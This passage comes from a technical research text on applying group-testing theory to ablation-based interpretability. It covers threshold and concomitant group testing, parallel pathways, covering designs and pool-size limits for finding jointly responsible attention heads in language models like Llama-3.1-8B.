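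The direct evidence comes from small groups of neurons. Yavuz compared the minimal sets for 28 model-question pairs in which ablating all 12 selected neurons changed the answer. In 17 pairs, at least two minimal sets had no neuron in common. In nine others, any two sets that changed the answer shared at least one neuron. The model had favoured the right answer by a wide margin in all nine. For Qwen3-1.7B on the Lion King riddle, Yavuz confirmed four sets by letting the model write its answer, and all four contained the same two neurons.

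Part of this overlap is unavoidable, because the smallest sets in the other two models had seven and eight neurons, and any two sets of that size chosen from 12 neurons must overlap. The results therefore do not show how often minimal sets would overlap in a search over a whole network. They show that overlap is common among the neurons that matter most for an answer, and they give no evidence that minimal sets are placed at random.

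Overlap between sets weakens the guarantees considerably. Austhof and colleagues' lower bound on the chance of isolating a set in a bundle falls as components belong to more sets. For ten pairs among 1,024 heads, the bound is below zero, and so guarantees nothing, if any head belongs to two pairs. COMP still never misses a responsible set, however the sets overlap, but it needs more tests to rule out the wrong ones. In the example with heads U and V, if the pools were sized for 21 separate pairs, only about one test in 2,900 would settle whether U and V are a pair.

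*Learning Low Degree Hypergraphs* (Balkanski, Hanguir and Wang, 2022) assumes limited overlap between sets instead of random placement. If no component belongs to more than one set, its method finds all the sets, whatever their size, in on the order of n log⁵ n tests. This number doesn't grow exponentially with set size, but for 1,024 heads it is about 100 million before constant factors. If the sets are of equal size and a component may belong to two of them, the bound that Pham and Ta quote from the same work exceeds 800 billion tests.

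A known, regular pattern of overlap can reduce the number of tests needed. In the earlier example of three parallel pathways of ten heads each, every head belongs to 100 of the 1,000 minimal ablation sets. The COMP formula gives about 56,500 tests for 1,000 unrelated triples. But there are far fewer ways to choose three groups of ten heads than to choose 1,000 triples, so the counting bound for finding the pathways is only 232 tests.

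## Behaviour lost once enough components are removed: threshold group testing

In threshold group testing, k of the n components are responsible, and a test is positive when its pool contains any t or more of them. In the earlier example, five heads each add 1.0 to the model's lead for the right answer. The lead is 2.5 with all five on, so removing any three takes it below the cut-off of zero. Here k is 5 and t is 3. ADDER gates can produce this kind of response.

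Damaschke introduced the model in *Threshold Group Testing* (2006), mainly as a mathematical extension of group testing. One application he had in mind was knock-out experiments in cell biology, where researchers can turn individual factors on and off, much as in ablation. He also pointed out that testing items one at a time reveals nothing if t is at least two. In the example, all 1,024 single ablations are negative.

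### Why symmetry saves tests

The threshold model is a special case of complex group testing in which every group of t responsible components is a minimal ablation set. In the five-head example, the five heads determine all ten minimal sets of three, so the counting bound is 44 tests, the same as when removing any one of the five breaks the behaviour. The bound would be 253 tests if the researcher knew only that there were ten sets of three.

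Symmetry also makes informative pools more common. Suppose there are ten responsible heads and t is 3. For every three of them, a cover-free design must include a pool that contains those three and none of the other seven. At the best pool size, about one random pool in 450 does this for a given three. If any three responsible heads have the same effect, the researcher only has to find out which heads are responsible, and a pool that tests one of them can include any two of the other nine. About one random pool in 12 contains a given responsible head and exactly two of the others.

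*Improved Constructions for Non-adaptive Threshold Group Testing* (Cheraghchi, 2010) showed that fixed designs that never fail need only about k² log k · log(n/k) tests when made for a fixed threshold t, whereas treating the problem as a hidden hypergraph takes on the order of k^(t+1) log(n/k). For ten responsible heads and t = 3, k² is 100 and k^(t+1) is 10,000. No such design can do much better, since at least on the order of k² log n/log k tests are necessary, as in ordinary group testing.

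### Keeping known heads ablated

If the researcher already knows t − 1 responsible heads, keeping them ablated in every test turns the problem into ordinary group testing. One more responsible head is then enough for a positive test. Damaschke credits this trick to earlier work on other kinds of group testing. In the five-head example, it works as follows:

1. Find one minimal ablation set by repeated halving. This takes at most 33 tests, and the size of the set shows that t is 3.
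2. Keep two of its members ablated from now on, and leave the third on.
3. Ablate all the heads not yet identified as responsible, along with the two. If the test is positive, find another responsible head by halving, which takes at most ten tests. Leave that head on and repeat this step until the test is negative.

Finding the two remaining heads takes at most 20 tests, and the three checks in step 3 bring the total to 56. If the researcher knows k and t beforehand, 50 tests are enough because no checks are needed. This is the same number as for five heads that each act alone.

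For the first step, Damaschke used a different search that takes on the order of t² log n tests, and asked whether fewer would be enough. The repeated halving described earlier needs only about t log₂ n. After this step, the tests no longer need to be adaptive. The researcher can keep two heads ablated and use the design with 121 fixed pools to find the remaining responsible heads, running all its tests at the same time.

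A drawback is that the tests become more sensitive to unrelated components. With two of the five heads off, the lead is only 0.5 instead of 2.5, so removing fifty unrelated heads that each lower it by slightly more than 0.01 would produce a positive test.

Another trick would, in principle, need no known heads. If a pool can contain each item t times, a single responsible item can reach the threshold, but Coja-Oghlan, van der Hofstad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithms for Threshold Group Testing* that this works only if the test counts each copy separately. Ablation does not meet this condition, because replacing a head's output with zero twice has the same effect as doing it once. Flipping the sign of the head's output would change an exactly additive sum twice as much as zeroing it, but that is no longer an ablation, and later layers might receive values unlike any they normally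 process.

### Fixed pools without known heads

A non-adaptive search cannot start from known heads, but it can use many random background pools, some of which will contain exactly t − 1 responsible heads by chance. Cheraghchi's product construction combines every background pool with every pool of an ordinary design, so the number of tests is the number of background pools times the number of ordinary pools.

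For the five-head example, suppose the researcher forms 20 background pools, including each head with probability 0.4, and combines each of them with all 121 pools of the earlier design. This makes 2,420 tests. The researcher then runs COMP separately for each background:

- If the background contains exactly two responsible heads, COMP reports the other three.
- If it contains fewer than two, COMP may miss responsible heads but reports no irrelevant ones.
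- If it contains three or more, all 121 tests are positive, and the researcher discards them.

Combining the reports gives exactly the right five heads with at least 95% probability. Several backgrounds are necessary because the background heads are in every pool, and therefore in every negative test, so COMP always clears them. Bui, Chee and Vu (2024), in *Efficient designs for threshold group testing without gap*, warn that any non-adaptive scheme based on known items can wrongly clear those items. For the same reason, a researcher who keeps known heads ablated must add them back to COMP's output.

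The asymptotic bounds hide large constants. In *Improved non-adaptive algorithms for threshold group testing with a gap*, Bui, Cheraghchi and Echizen (2020) report that Cheraghchi's bound includes a factor of (8t)^t, which is 13,824 for t = 3 and more than a million for t = 4. They consider it too large to ignore in practice. Cheraghchi's result also lacks an efficient decoder, since it shows only that the tests contain enough information.

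One fast decoding method uses pools containing exactly t responsible heads. In such a pool, all t heads must be off for the test to be positive, so they form the pool's only minimal ablation set. As explained earlier, the researcher can find a single set by ordinary group testing on the heads left on. *Efficiently Decodable Non-Adaptive Threshold Group Testing* (Bui, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2017) does this for enough pools to cover all the responsible items. The later method of Bui, Chee and Vu needs on the order of k³ log² n · log(n/k) tests for a fixed t. Its decoding time is polynomial in k and log n, whereas an earlier decoder had to examine every group of t items. For triples of heads in Llama-3.1-8B, examining every group is still feasible, so faster decoding hardly justifies the extra tests.

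### Uncertain outcomes near the cut-off

Damaschke's original model has two thresholds, ℓ and u. A test is negative if the pool contains at most ℓ responsible items, positive if it contains at least u, and can be either in between. The gap, g = u − ℓ − 1, is the number of counts for which the outcome can be either, and it is zero in the model described so far.

A graded metric can easily create an inconclusive range. In the five-head example, suppose the other heads in a pool can lower the lead by up to 0.7 in total. With one responsible head off, the lead is at least 0.8, so the test is negative. With three off, it is at most −0.5, so the test is positive. With two off, it can be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.5, and the outcome depends on the other heads in the pool. Here ℓ is 1, u is 3 and the gap is 1. Bui, Cheraghchi and Echizen trace the idea of an inconclusive range to Dorfman's difficulty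 in choosing a cut-off.

With a gap, exact recovery can be impossible however many tests the researcher runs. Damaschke proved that if there are at least u + g responsible items, the researcher can always find a set that wrongly includes at most g items and omits at most g responsible ones. In the example, at most one reported head is irrelevant and at most one responsible head is missing.

The proof assumes that the researcher tests every group of u heads and reports any set consistent with all the outcomes. If the reported set included two irrelevant heads, X and Y, ablating them with one other reported head would switch off at most one responsible head, so the test would have to be negative. But if the reported set were correct, all three heads would be responsible and the test would have to be positive, so the set would be inconsistent with that outcome. The same argument, with the true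 and reported sets exchanged, shows that the reported set cannot omit two responsible heads.

No method can guarantee a better result. Suppose heads A, B, C, D and E are responsible, and the alternative is A, B, C, D and X. A pool with at most one head from the true set has at most two from the alternative, so a negative outcome is consistent with both sets. A pool with at least three from the true set has at least two from the alternative, so a positive outcome is too. If every pool in the gap, with exactly two heads from the true set, also happens to give an outcome consistent with the alternative, even testing all 2^1024 pools would not show whether E or X is responsible.

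This is a worst case, and there is no reason to expect a network's uncertain outcomes to mislead the researcher so consistently. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Threshold Group Testing* (2013) contrasts it with models in which outcomes in the gap are random. In those models, exact recovery is possible with high probability.

If the limits are unknown, Damaschke suggests choosing a low ℓ and a high u to be safe, but this weakens the guarantee and requires more tests. With ℓ = 0 and u = 4, up to three of the five heads could be wrong. Cheraghchi shows that fixed designs for the worst case need on the order of k^(g+2) tests, ignoring logarithmic factors, so each additional uncertain count multiplies the number of tests by about k.

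A gap also interferes with halving, because a positive test guarantees only ℓ + 1 responsible heads. If the researcher splits such a pool, all its parts may test negative. Keeping known heads ablated still lowers both limits, but the gap stays the same. The researcher can keep at most ℓ of them ablated, because with more, every later test could be positive.

### The exact limit for small error

Without a gap, and with a small chance of failure allowed, van der Hofstad and colleagues found the exact number of tests needed by constant-column designs when n is large. It is c · k · ln(n/k), where c is the smallest value, over all r > 0, of

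max{1/H(P(X ≤ t − 1)), θ/((1 − θ) · r · ln(1/(1 − P(X = t − 1))))}.

Here k = n^θ as before, r is the average number of responsible components per pool, and X is the number in a particular pool, which follows a Poisson distribution with mean r. H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is the average information in a test that is negative with probability q. For t = 1, the best r is ln 2, and the formula becomes the earlier one for ordinary group testing.

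The first term measures how much the tests reveal overall. It is smallest when half of them are positive, and then equals 1/ln 2, as in the counting bound. Changing the pool size can achieve this for any threshold. With five responsible heads among 1,024, half the tests are positive if the pools contain 133 heads for t = 1, 321 for t = 2 and 512 for t = 3. Raising the threshold therefore requires larger pools but adds no tests when responsible components are rare. The leading term for five heads is 38 tests for all three thresholds, although, as before, this is too low at this size.

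The second term comes from masking. A test is informative about a component only if its pool contains exactly t − 1 other responsible components, because otherwise the component doesn't change the outcome. Each component is in about rT/k of the T pools, so the chance that it is masked, meaning that none of its pools is informative, is about (1 − P(X = t − 1))^(rT/k). For no responsible component to be masked, k times this chance must be small. Solving for T gives the second term, because ln k equals θ/(1 − θ) times ln(n/k).

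When many components are responsible, masking is the limiting factor, and a higher threshold reduces the number of tests. The table gives the approximate point at which this starts and the reduction in tests beyond it.

| Threshold t | Masking sets the limit above θ = | Responsible heads among 1,024 | Fewer tests than for t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 17 | – |
| 2 | 0.48 | 28 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.52 | 38 | 37% |
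| 10 | 0.66 | 96 | 64% |

The saving occurs because each component can be in more pools. At the pool size that best avoids masking, a pool is informative about a given component 50% of the time when t = 1 and 29% of the time when t = 2. But each component is in 2.65 times as many pools when t = 2, so it has about 55% more informative tests on average.

Van der Hofstad and colleagues proved that constant-column designs with fewer tests fail for every fixed threshold t, and that slightly more tests are enough for t = 2. For higher thresholds, the second result depends on an inequality that they checked numerically up to t = 1,000 but did not prove.

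Coja-Oghlan and colleagues removed this condition with a different design. Their algorithm, SPOT, reaches the same number of tests for every fixed threshold and decodes in polynomial time. Like the best method for ordinary group testing, it works through a sequence of compartments. SPOT first uses extra tests to identify the responsible components in the first few compartments. It then classifies the rest using the number of responsible components already found in each pool, and finally corrects the remaining errors.

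SPOT is a method for very large n. For 1,024 heads, its formulas give three compartments, two of which need the extra tests. It is still unknown whether an entirely different design could use fewer tests.

When the share of responsible components stays the same as the total number of components n grows, a threshold makes the search harder. In ordinary group testing, testing each component individually takes only n tests. Van der Hofstad and colleagues proved that with a threshold t of two or more, fixed designs with pools of limited size need at least on the order of n log n tests. If t − 1 responsible components were already known and kept ablated, n tests would be enough again.

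### A different cut-off for each test

In the five-head example, the researcher can change t by moving the cut-off. With a cut-off of 2 for the lead, one responsible head is enough for a positive test. With cut-offs of 1, 0 and −1, it takes two, three and four heads. In *Group Testing with Selectable Thresholds*, Tran, McMorrow and Scarlett (2026) study a model in which each test can have its own threshold, up to some maximum.

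Their main method fixes two batches of tests in advance. The first batch uses a threshold of one, and COMP and DD both decode it, so only the components they classify differently remain uncertain. The second batch uses the highest threshold, γ. A test in this batch settles an uncertain component if its pool contains that component, exactly γ − 1 components confirmed by DD, and no other uncertain ones. Some of the random pools will happen to contain the right number of confirmed components, so the known-items trick works without waiting for the first batch's results.

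With a maximum threshold of two, the method needs about k log₂(n/k)/ln 2 + k ln k/0.636 tests. For five heads among 1,024, it needs 55 tests in the first batch and 13 in the second. By the earlier formula, DD can find all five with 55 ordinary tests, so the second batch helps only when many components are responsible. If the maximum threshold can be very high, a related method comes close to the counting bound.

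Choosing thresholds mainly makes decoding simpler, and may not reduce the number of tests much. Tran and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of tests, based on masking, for designs in which components are in similar numbers of pools and the pools overlap little. This bound is lowest when every test uses the highest threshold. For a single fixed threshold, it agrees with the masking term of van der Hofstad and colleagues and covers more designs.

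Tran and colleagues count each threshold as a separate test. But in ablation, one run gives the lead, which the researcher can compare with any number of thresholds without running the model again.

### Heads of unequal strength

The threshold model assumes that responsible heads are interchangeable, which is rarely exactly true. Suppose A adds 2.0 to the lead and B, C, D and E each add 0.75, so the five still add 5.0. The behaviour is gone once the ablated heads account for more than 2.5. The minimal ablation sets are now A with any one of the others, and B, C, D and E together.

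The known-items trick then depends on which head the researcher keeps ablated. Suppose halving has found {A, B}, which suggests that t is 2.

| Kept ablated | Other heads that give a positive test alone | What the researcher concludes |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E | five responsible heads |
| B | A | two responsible heads |

With B ablated, the lead is 1.75, and ablating any one of C, D or E as well lowers it only to 1.0. Even if the researcher keeps A ablated and finds all five heads, the threshold model wrongly predicts that ablating B and C will remove the behaviour.

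*Learning Boolean Halfspaces with Small Weights from Membership Queries* (Abasi, Abdi and Bshouty, 2014) studies the general problem of unequal weights. It compares the problem to finding the weights of similar-looking objects with a scale that shows only whether a group's total weight exceeds an unknown limit. If n objects have whole-number weights from 0 to w, and any number of them may have a positive weight, the worst case requires on the order of n^w tests. The paper gives a two-round method that uses n^O(w) tests.

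Even a slight inequality can have this effect. In the earlier example, the behaviour is lost when one particular pair, or any three, of the 1,024 heads are removed. This is a weighted threshold in which the two heads in the pair have weight 3, all the others have weight 2, and a test is positive at a total of 6. Finding the pair can take 523,775 tests. But every head is responsible in that example, so the search is much harder than one for a few responsible heads.

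Negative weights, which represent heads that work against the right answer, make the problem harder still. Ablating these heads can bring the behaviour back. Abasi, Abdi and Bshouty cite a proof that with weights of −1, 0 and 1, the worst case takes nearly 2^n tests, about as many as there are possible pools.

When the search returns only a few heads, the researcher can check whether they are interchangeable by testing every combination. Five heads have 31 non-empty combinations, which take just over five minutes to test at ten seconds each. These tests show every minimal ablation set among the five, even if the heads have unequal weights. They cannot show a head that the search missed, so the search is worth repeating with a different member of the first set kept ablated.

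## Parallel pathways that must all be broken

In the threshold model, all responsible heads are interchangeable as ablation targets. When a behaviour runs along several parallel pathways, heads are interchangeable only within a pathway. Suppose heads A, B and D form one chain that produces the right answer, and E, G and H form another. Each chain fails if any of its heads is ablated, but either chain alone is enough to preserve the behaviour. Ablating A, B and D together therefore preserves the behaviour, while ablating only B and G removes it because both chains are broken.

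A pool is therefore positive exactly when it contains at least one member of every pathway. As in the earlier example with two pathways, all single ablations are negative, and the minimal ablation sets are the nine pairs with one head from each chain. Chen and colleagues give two identical, separate chains joined by an OR as an example of a structure that standard circuit discovery finds only in part.

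*Concomitant Group Testing*, by Bui and Scarlett, studies this rule in the abstract. It assumes m sets with no items in common, and a test is positive if its pool contains at least one item from each set. With m = 1, this is ordinary group testing. The paper's examples include drugs that work only in combination and attackers who must each breach a different defence. It makes no claim about the components of neural networks, so treating its sets as pathways is an interpretation, and useful only if a network behaves this way.

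Biologists already look for the same pattern in yeast, where they have measured growth after knocking out nearly every pair of non-essential genes. *A novel ILP framework to identify compensatory pathways in genetic interaction networks* (Garcia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) searches these measurements for two groups of genes that can compensate for each other. Knocking out one gene from each group harms the yeast much more than expected, while knocking out two from the same group harms it less than expected because the other group compensates. The search starts from a nearly complete table of pairs, and testing every pair of 1,024 heads would take 523,776 tests.

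### Finding two pathways step by step

Bui and Scarlett's adaptive algorithm first finds one member of each pathway:

1. Divide the heads into four equal groups and ablate every combination of two groups, which takes six tests.
2. Choose a combination that tests positive, leave all other heads on from now on, and divide the chosen heads into four groups again.
3. Stop when a positive pool contains only two heads.

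At least one of the six tests must be positive, because any two components, one from each pathway, lie in at most two of the four groups, and at least one of the six pools contains those groups.

With eight heads, A to H, the groups are {A, B}, {C, D}, {E, F} and {G, H}. Ablating A to D leaves one chain intact and ablating E to H leaves the other, so both tests are negative. The other four pairs of groups test positive. The researcher chooses the pair containing A, B, E and F, tests the six pairs of heads within it, and finds that ablating A and E together gives a positive test.

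The rest of the search uses the known-items trick from threshold group testing. While E is ablated, its pathway is broken, so also ablating another head gives a positive test only if that head is in A's pathway. Keeping A ablated instead finds the heads in E's pathway.

| Head also ablated | With E off | With A off |
|---|---|---|
| B | positive | negative |
| C | negative | negative |
| D | positive | negative |
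| F | negative | negative |
| G | negative | positive |
| H | negative | positive |

The pathways are therefore {A, B, D} and {E, G, H}. Finding them took 24 tests, only slightly fewer than the 28 needed to test every pair, but the advantage grows quickly with the number of heads.

For two pathways with s₁ and s₂ heads among n, the counting bound is of order s₁ log(n/s₁) + s₂ log(n/s₂). Bui and Scarlett prove that the number of tests their adaptive algorithm needs is within a constant factor of this bound. For two pathways of three heads each among 1,024, the counting bound is 54 tests. Their algorithm takes up to 54 tests to find the first pair and about 323 more to find the remaining heads, in 11 rounds. Repeated halving takes longer but uses far fewer tests. The prefix search described earlier finds a pair in at most 20 tests, and each of the four remaining heads takes at most ten, for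 a total of at most 60 if the researcher knows the sizes of the pathways.

The adaptive algorithm also has a version for m pathways, whose test count exceeds the lower bound by a term of order m² log n. That term comes from finding one member of each pathway, which the prefix search does in about m log₂ n tests. For the earlier example of three pathways of ten heads, repeated halving needs at most 300 tests in total, compared with a counting bound of 232.

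### Fixing the pools in advance

A fixed plan has to rule out every pair of heads that does not break both pathways. Any such pair leaves at least one pathway untouched, so a pool that contains the pair and none of that pathway's heads will test negative. If the longer pathway has s_max heads, a cover-free design for any two heads and any s_max others provides all these pools.

The decoder lists the pairs that appear in no negative test. It then picks any pair on the list, such as A and E. The heads paired with E on the list form A's pathway, and the heads paired with A form E's pathway.

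This method never fails, and takes on the order of s_max³ log(n/s_max) tests. *Concomitant Group Testing* gives an explicit formula, by which 944 tests are enough for two pathways of three heads each among 1,024 heads, and about 14,800 are enough for two pathways of ten. If a 1% risk of failure is acceptable, about 380 random pools are enough for the pathways of three, with the same decoder and each head entering each pool with probability 0.4.

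For longer pathways, Bui and Scarlett give randomised methods whose cost grows more slowly. In the example, the two-round version works as follows:

1. Form two batches of ten random pools, each with about 171 heads. Test the 20 pools, and also every combination of a pool from one batch with a pool from the other, which makes 120 tests.
2. Find two negative pools, P and Q, whose combination is positive. P must break one pathway and Q the other. Such a combination exists about 99% of the time.
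3. Keep P ablated and use an ordinary fixed design to find the pathway that P leaves intact. At the same time, do the same with Q.

For pathways of three heads, 77 of the 121 pools in the earlier design are enough for each search in step 3, which brings the total to 274 tests. Unlike the background pools in threshold group testing, P cannot hide the heads the researcher is looking for, because it contains no member of the intact pathway.

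In general, the two-round method needs on the order of s_max log n tests. A third round reduces this to s_max log(n/s_max), which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

To finish in one round, the researcher has to run the ordinary design with each of the 20 pools as background, because it isn't yet known which pools are useful. This takes on the order of (s_max²/s_min) log n tests, where s_min is the size of the shorter pathway. More tests are needed when the lengths differ, because few random pools hit the short pathway and miss the long one. In the example, the one-round version takes 1,660 tests, more than the 944 that give certainty. Its test count grows more slowly, so it uses fewer tests only for longer pathways.

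The randomised methods assume that the researcher knows at least roughly how large the pathways are. Like the fixed plan, they cover only two pathways. Bui and Scarlett leave open how to design tests with few rounds for three or more pathways.

### Pathways compared with unrelated pairs

A researcher who ignored the pathways could search for all s₁·s₂ pairs with the methods for hidden hypergraphs. The table compares the two approaches for 1,024 heads. The last two rows give the randomised bounds only up to constant factors.

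| Tests | Two pathways of 3 | Any 9 pairs | Two pathways of 10 | Any 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting bound | 54 | 153 | 156 | 1,376 |
| Enough for fixed pools that never fail | 944 | 11,400 | 14,800 | 523,776 |
| Order for one random round | 30 | 810 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Order for two random rounds | 30 | 190 | 100 | 4,600 |

Repeated halving finds the two pathways of three components each in 60 tests, whereas a method that must allow for any nine pairs needs at least 153 to guarantee success. For 100 unrelated pairs, the formula for fixed pools gives more than six million tests, which is more than the 523,776 needed to test every pair separately.

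The saving depends on the pathway model being right, while the more general methods would find the pairs whatever their arrangement.

### When the pathways share a head

These theorems all assume that the pathways share no components, but circuits in language models often overlap. For the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports two circuits that share 96 of their 2,351 edges, even though the search penalised overlap. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a core of edges common to most circuits for a copying task recovered at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest model.

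Suppose that in the eight-head example, the chain of E, G and H also needs D. Ablating D alone now breaks both pathways. The minimal ablation sets are {D} and the six pairs that combine A or B with E, G or H. As with any head that acts alone, ablating a pool that contains D removes the behaviour whether or not the pool also contains one of these pairs, so the test can't reveal them.

The adaptive algorithm can still succeed if it starts from A and E. Ablating D together with either one gives a positive test, so D correctly appears in both pathways. But the pool {A, B, C, D} is now positive too, and the search could end with C and D as its first pair. Keeping D ablated would then make every later test positive, and every head would seem to belong to a pathway. Two extra tests, ablating each member of the first pair alone, prevent this mistake. The researcher can then leave D on and search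 for the other heads.

In a fixed plan, D never appears in a negative test, so the decoder lists it as a partner of every other head. The researcher can therefore recognise D easily, set it aside, and use the remaining pairs to find the rest of each pathway.

A component can appear in both reported pathways even if removing it alone does not break the behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes three such edges in GPT-2. Removing any one of them left accuracy on the Mary-and-John task at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. These results fit a threshold of two, where the behaviour needs any two of the three edges, or three overlapping pathways with two edges each. Two separate pathways could not produce them, because at least two of the edges would be in the same pathway, and removing those two would leave the other pathway intact. Starting from any two of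 the edges, the algorithm would assign the third to both pathways, but the third is not a shared link, because ablating it alone does not break the behaviour.

A substitute inside a pathway causes a different error. Garcia and colleagues give the example of two similar genes that can replace each other, so their pathway still works when either one is knocked out. Suppose heads F and G can replace each other in the same way. With A off, ablating F or G alone gives a negative test, and only ablating both breaks the second pathway. Testing one head at a time therefore misses both. Halving with larger pools reports whichever comes later in the list, then leaves it on and misses the other. Retesting each reported head with only A off reveals the error, because ablating F or G alone gives a negative test.

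The model also assumes that every outcome is correct. The adaptive algorithm can reveal some errors, because six negative tests in one round are impossible if there are two pathways and the previous positive result was right. It cannot reveal a false positive at the last step this way, because no round follows, so the researcher would have to repeat the test on the final pair.

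## How many components can be ablated at once

The designs in the previous sections set no limit on how many components one test can ablate, and finding joint causes requires ablating many. If each component enters a pool with probability p, the pool contains a given pair with probability p². For an even chance of including one unknown pair, a pool must hold about 71% of all components, or 724 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The share rises to 79% for a triple and 87% for a set of five.

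A model with that many heads ablated loses every ability, including the behaviour being studied, so the test is positive whether or not the pool contains the pair. Repeated halving has the same problem because its first test ablates 512 heads. It would still return a minimal ablation set, but that set could well have a hundred or more members and would show only how many heads the model can do without.

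### How much a model can lose

Bair and colleagues ablated between 1% and 5% of the heads per test, depending on the model and the task. They tried up to 10%, but warn that ablating too many heads harms the whole network and hides what individual heads contribute. For maths in Llama-3.1-8B, they chose 2%, or about 20 heads.

Other models have tolerated somewhat more. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found that in a model with 1,920 heads, ablating 128 (7%) caused no significant loss of accuracy on maths problems, and ablating 256 (13%) caused only a small loss. Ablating 512 random heads (27%) reduced accuracy from 64% to 39%, even excluding answers the model never finished.

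The damage also depends on which heads are ablated. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B to complete abstract patterns such as AAABAAA by choosing from four options. Zeroing 800 random heads, 15.6% of the total, reduced its accuracy from 71.5% to below 50%. Zeroing 800 heads that attend to the odd symbol out reduced it only to 63.5%, while zeroing just the 125 most influential heads reduced it to below chance.

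The limit therefore varies by model and task, and a researcher has to measure it by ablating random sets of increasing size. The calculations below use a limit of 51 heads, which is 5% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

### The covering bound

A pool can reveal a jointly responsible set only if it contains the whole set. To be sure of finding an unknown set of s components, the pools must between them contain every possible set of that size. Mathematicians call such a collection of pools a covering design. A pool of g components contains C(g, s) sets of size s, and there are C(n, s) sets altogether, so the researcher needs at least

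C(n, s) / C(g, s)

pools. A pool of 51 heads contains 1,275 of the 523,776 pairs, which gives 411 tests. It contains 20,825 of the 178 million triples, which gives 8,569 tests. The counting bound was only 19 for a pair and 28 for a triple. For sets of five, the covering bound is about four million tests, or 15 months at ten seconds each.

| Heads per pool | Least tests to cover single heads | Pairs | Triples |
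|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 103 | 11,640 | 1,486,942 |
| 20 (2%) | 52 | 2,757 | 156,521 |
| 51 (5%) | 21 | 411 | 8,569 |
| 102 (10%) | 11 | 102 | 1,040 |
| 512 (50%) | 2 | 5 | 9 |

The bound on the number of tests is roughly (n/g)^s, so halving the pool size doubles the bound for single heads and multiplies it by about four for pairs and eight for triples. For pairs, this bound falls below the counting bound only when a pool can hold at least about 236 heads, or 23% of the model's heads.

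Adaptive testing does not avoid the need for this many pools. Until some pool contains the responsible pair, every test is negative, and a negative test rules out only the pairs in its own pool. Accepting a risk of failure reduces the number of pools only in proportion to that risk, so a 50% chance of catching a random pair still takes 206 pools.

A fixed plan needs even more tests, because its outcomes must also show which pair in the positive pool is responsible. With 51 heads per pool, a test is positive for one pair in 411 and yields 0.025 bits of information. Identifying one of 523,776 pairs takes 19 bits, so the plan needs at least 771 tests.

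### How closely real pools approach the bound

The covering bound assumes that no two pools share a pair, which is usually impossible. Each head must share a pool with each of the 1,023 others, and a pool contains at most 50 others, so each head must be in at least 21 pools. The 1,024 heads therefore take up at least 21,504 places, which requires at least 422 pools of 51. The same argument for triples gives 8,634 pools. *Asymptotically optimal covering designs* credits this refinement to Schönheim. It also describes Rödl's result that if the pool size and set size stay fixed while n grows, the best designs contain each set only slightly more than once on average.

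*New constructions for covering designs* builds coverings from finite geometries in which any two points lie on a common line. One of these geometries provides a good design for finding pairs among 1,024 heads. It has 553 points and 553 lines, with 24 points on each line. If the researcher assigns at most two heads to each point and makes every line a pool, each pool has at most 48 heads and every pair is in at least one pool. Once a pool tests positive, halving finds the pair in at most 12 more tests, for a total of at most 565. At ten seconds each, 565 tests take just over an hour and a half.

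Random pools are simpler but less efficient. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) gives a short proof, attributed to Erdős and Spencer, of how many are enough. About 2,940 random pools of 51 heads would miss about 411 pairs on average, and adding one pool for each missed pair completes the covering with about 3,350 pools in total.

The limit also raises the number of pools needed to find several sets at once. In the earlier example of ten separate pairs, COMP needed about 500 random pools of about 324 heads each. With 51 heads per pool, it needs about 6,800 pools, because each irrelevant pair still has to appear in a negative test.

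### Small pools when single heads are responsible

Limiting the pool size does much less harm when ablating any one responsible head breaks the behaviour. Aldridge and colleagues point out that testing n components in pools of at most g takes at least n/g tests, since fewer would leave some component untested. With at most 51 heads per pool, this minimum is 21 tests, fewer than the 44 that the counting bound already requires for five responsible heads.

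In *Nearly Optimal Sparse Group Testing*, Gandikota, Grigorescu and colleagues (2018) studied pools of g items, where g is much smaller than n/k and k is the number of responsible items. They proved that fixed designs need a constant multiple of n/g tests, and that random pools decoded with COMP achieve this. The lower bound holds because small pools are nearly always negative, so each result gives little information. The effect is mild for five heads and pools of 51. About 23% of tests are positive, each test yields 0.77 bits, and the minimum for a fixed plan rises from 44 tests to 56.

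Adaptive schemes come close to the limit. *Improved Bounds and Algorithms for Sparsity-Constrained Group Testing* (Tan and Scarlett, 2020) describes one whose number of tests approaches n/g when n is large and the pools are small. *Near-Optimal Sparsity-Constrained Group Testing* (Gebhard, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues, 2020) gives a figure of about n/g + k log₂ g tests, which is 48 for the five heads.

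For very small pools and few responsible items, Gebhard and colleagues also found that fixed plans need about 2n/(g + 1) tests, nearly twice as many as adaptive ones. If two components appeared in the same pool and no other, the tests could not distinguish them. So each pool can have at most one component that appears nowhere else, and every other component must be in at least two pools. With ten heads per pool, a fixed plan takes about 187 tests and an adaptive one about 119.

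*Small-Error Cascaded Group Testing* (2026) proves a lower bound of nearly the same form, also with an n/g term, for a related model in which a test can return more than a yes or no.

### Heads that affect every task

A few heads can ruin a test even when the pool is small. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues found three "universal heads", whose ablation damages many unrelated abilities. These heads turned up repeatedly in compressed-sensing searches for different abilities. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when each head is ablated alone. "General" is the average of four tests of knowledge and reasoning.

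| Head | Maths | Code | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −13.2 |
| Layer 1, head 29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | −37.9 |
| Layer 1, head 31 | −81.2 | −40.9 | −25.8 |

With head 29 of layer 1 turned off, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on maths problems. On one set of programming tasks, it always returned the same function for checking prime numbers. Bair and colleagues found universal heads in all three Llama models they studied and in two of the three Qwen models, all in the first two layers.

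Each of the two heads in layer 1 is by itself a minimal ablation set for maths, but a trivial one, since the model needs these heads for almost everything. One or both of them appear in 91% of random pools of 724 heads and 10% of random pools of 51, and make those pools positive. In the design with 553 pools, the two heads could make 47 pools positive even if no pair of heads were jointly responsible.

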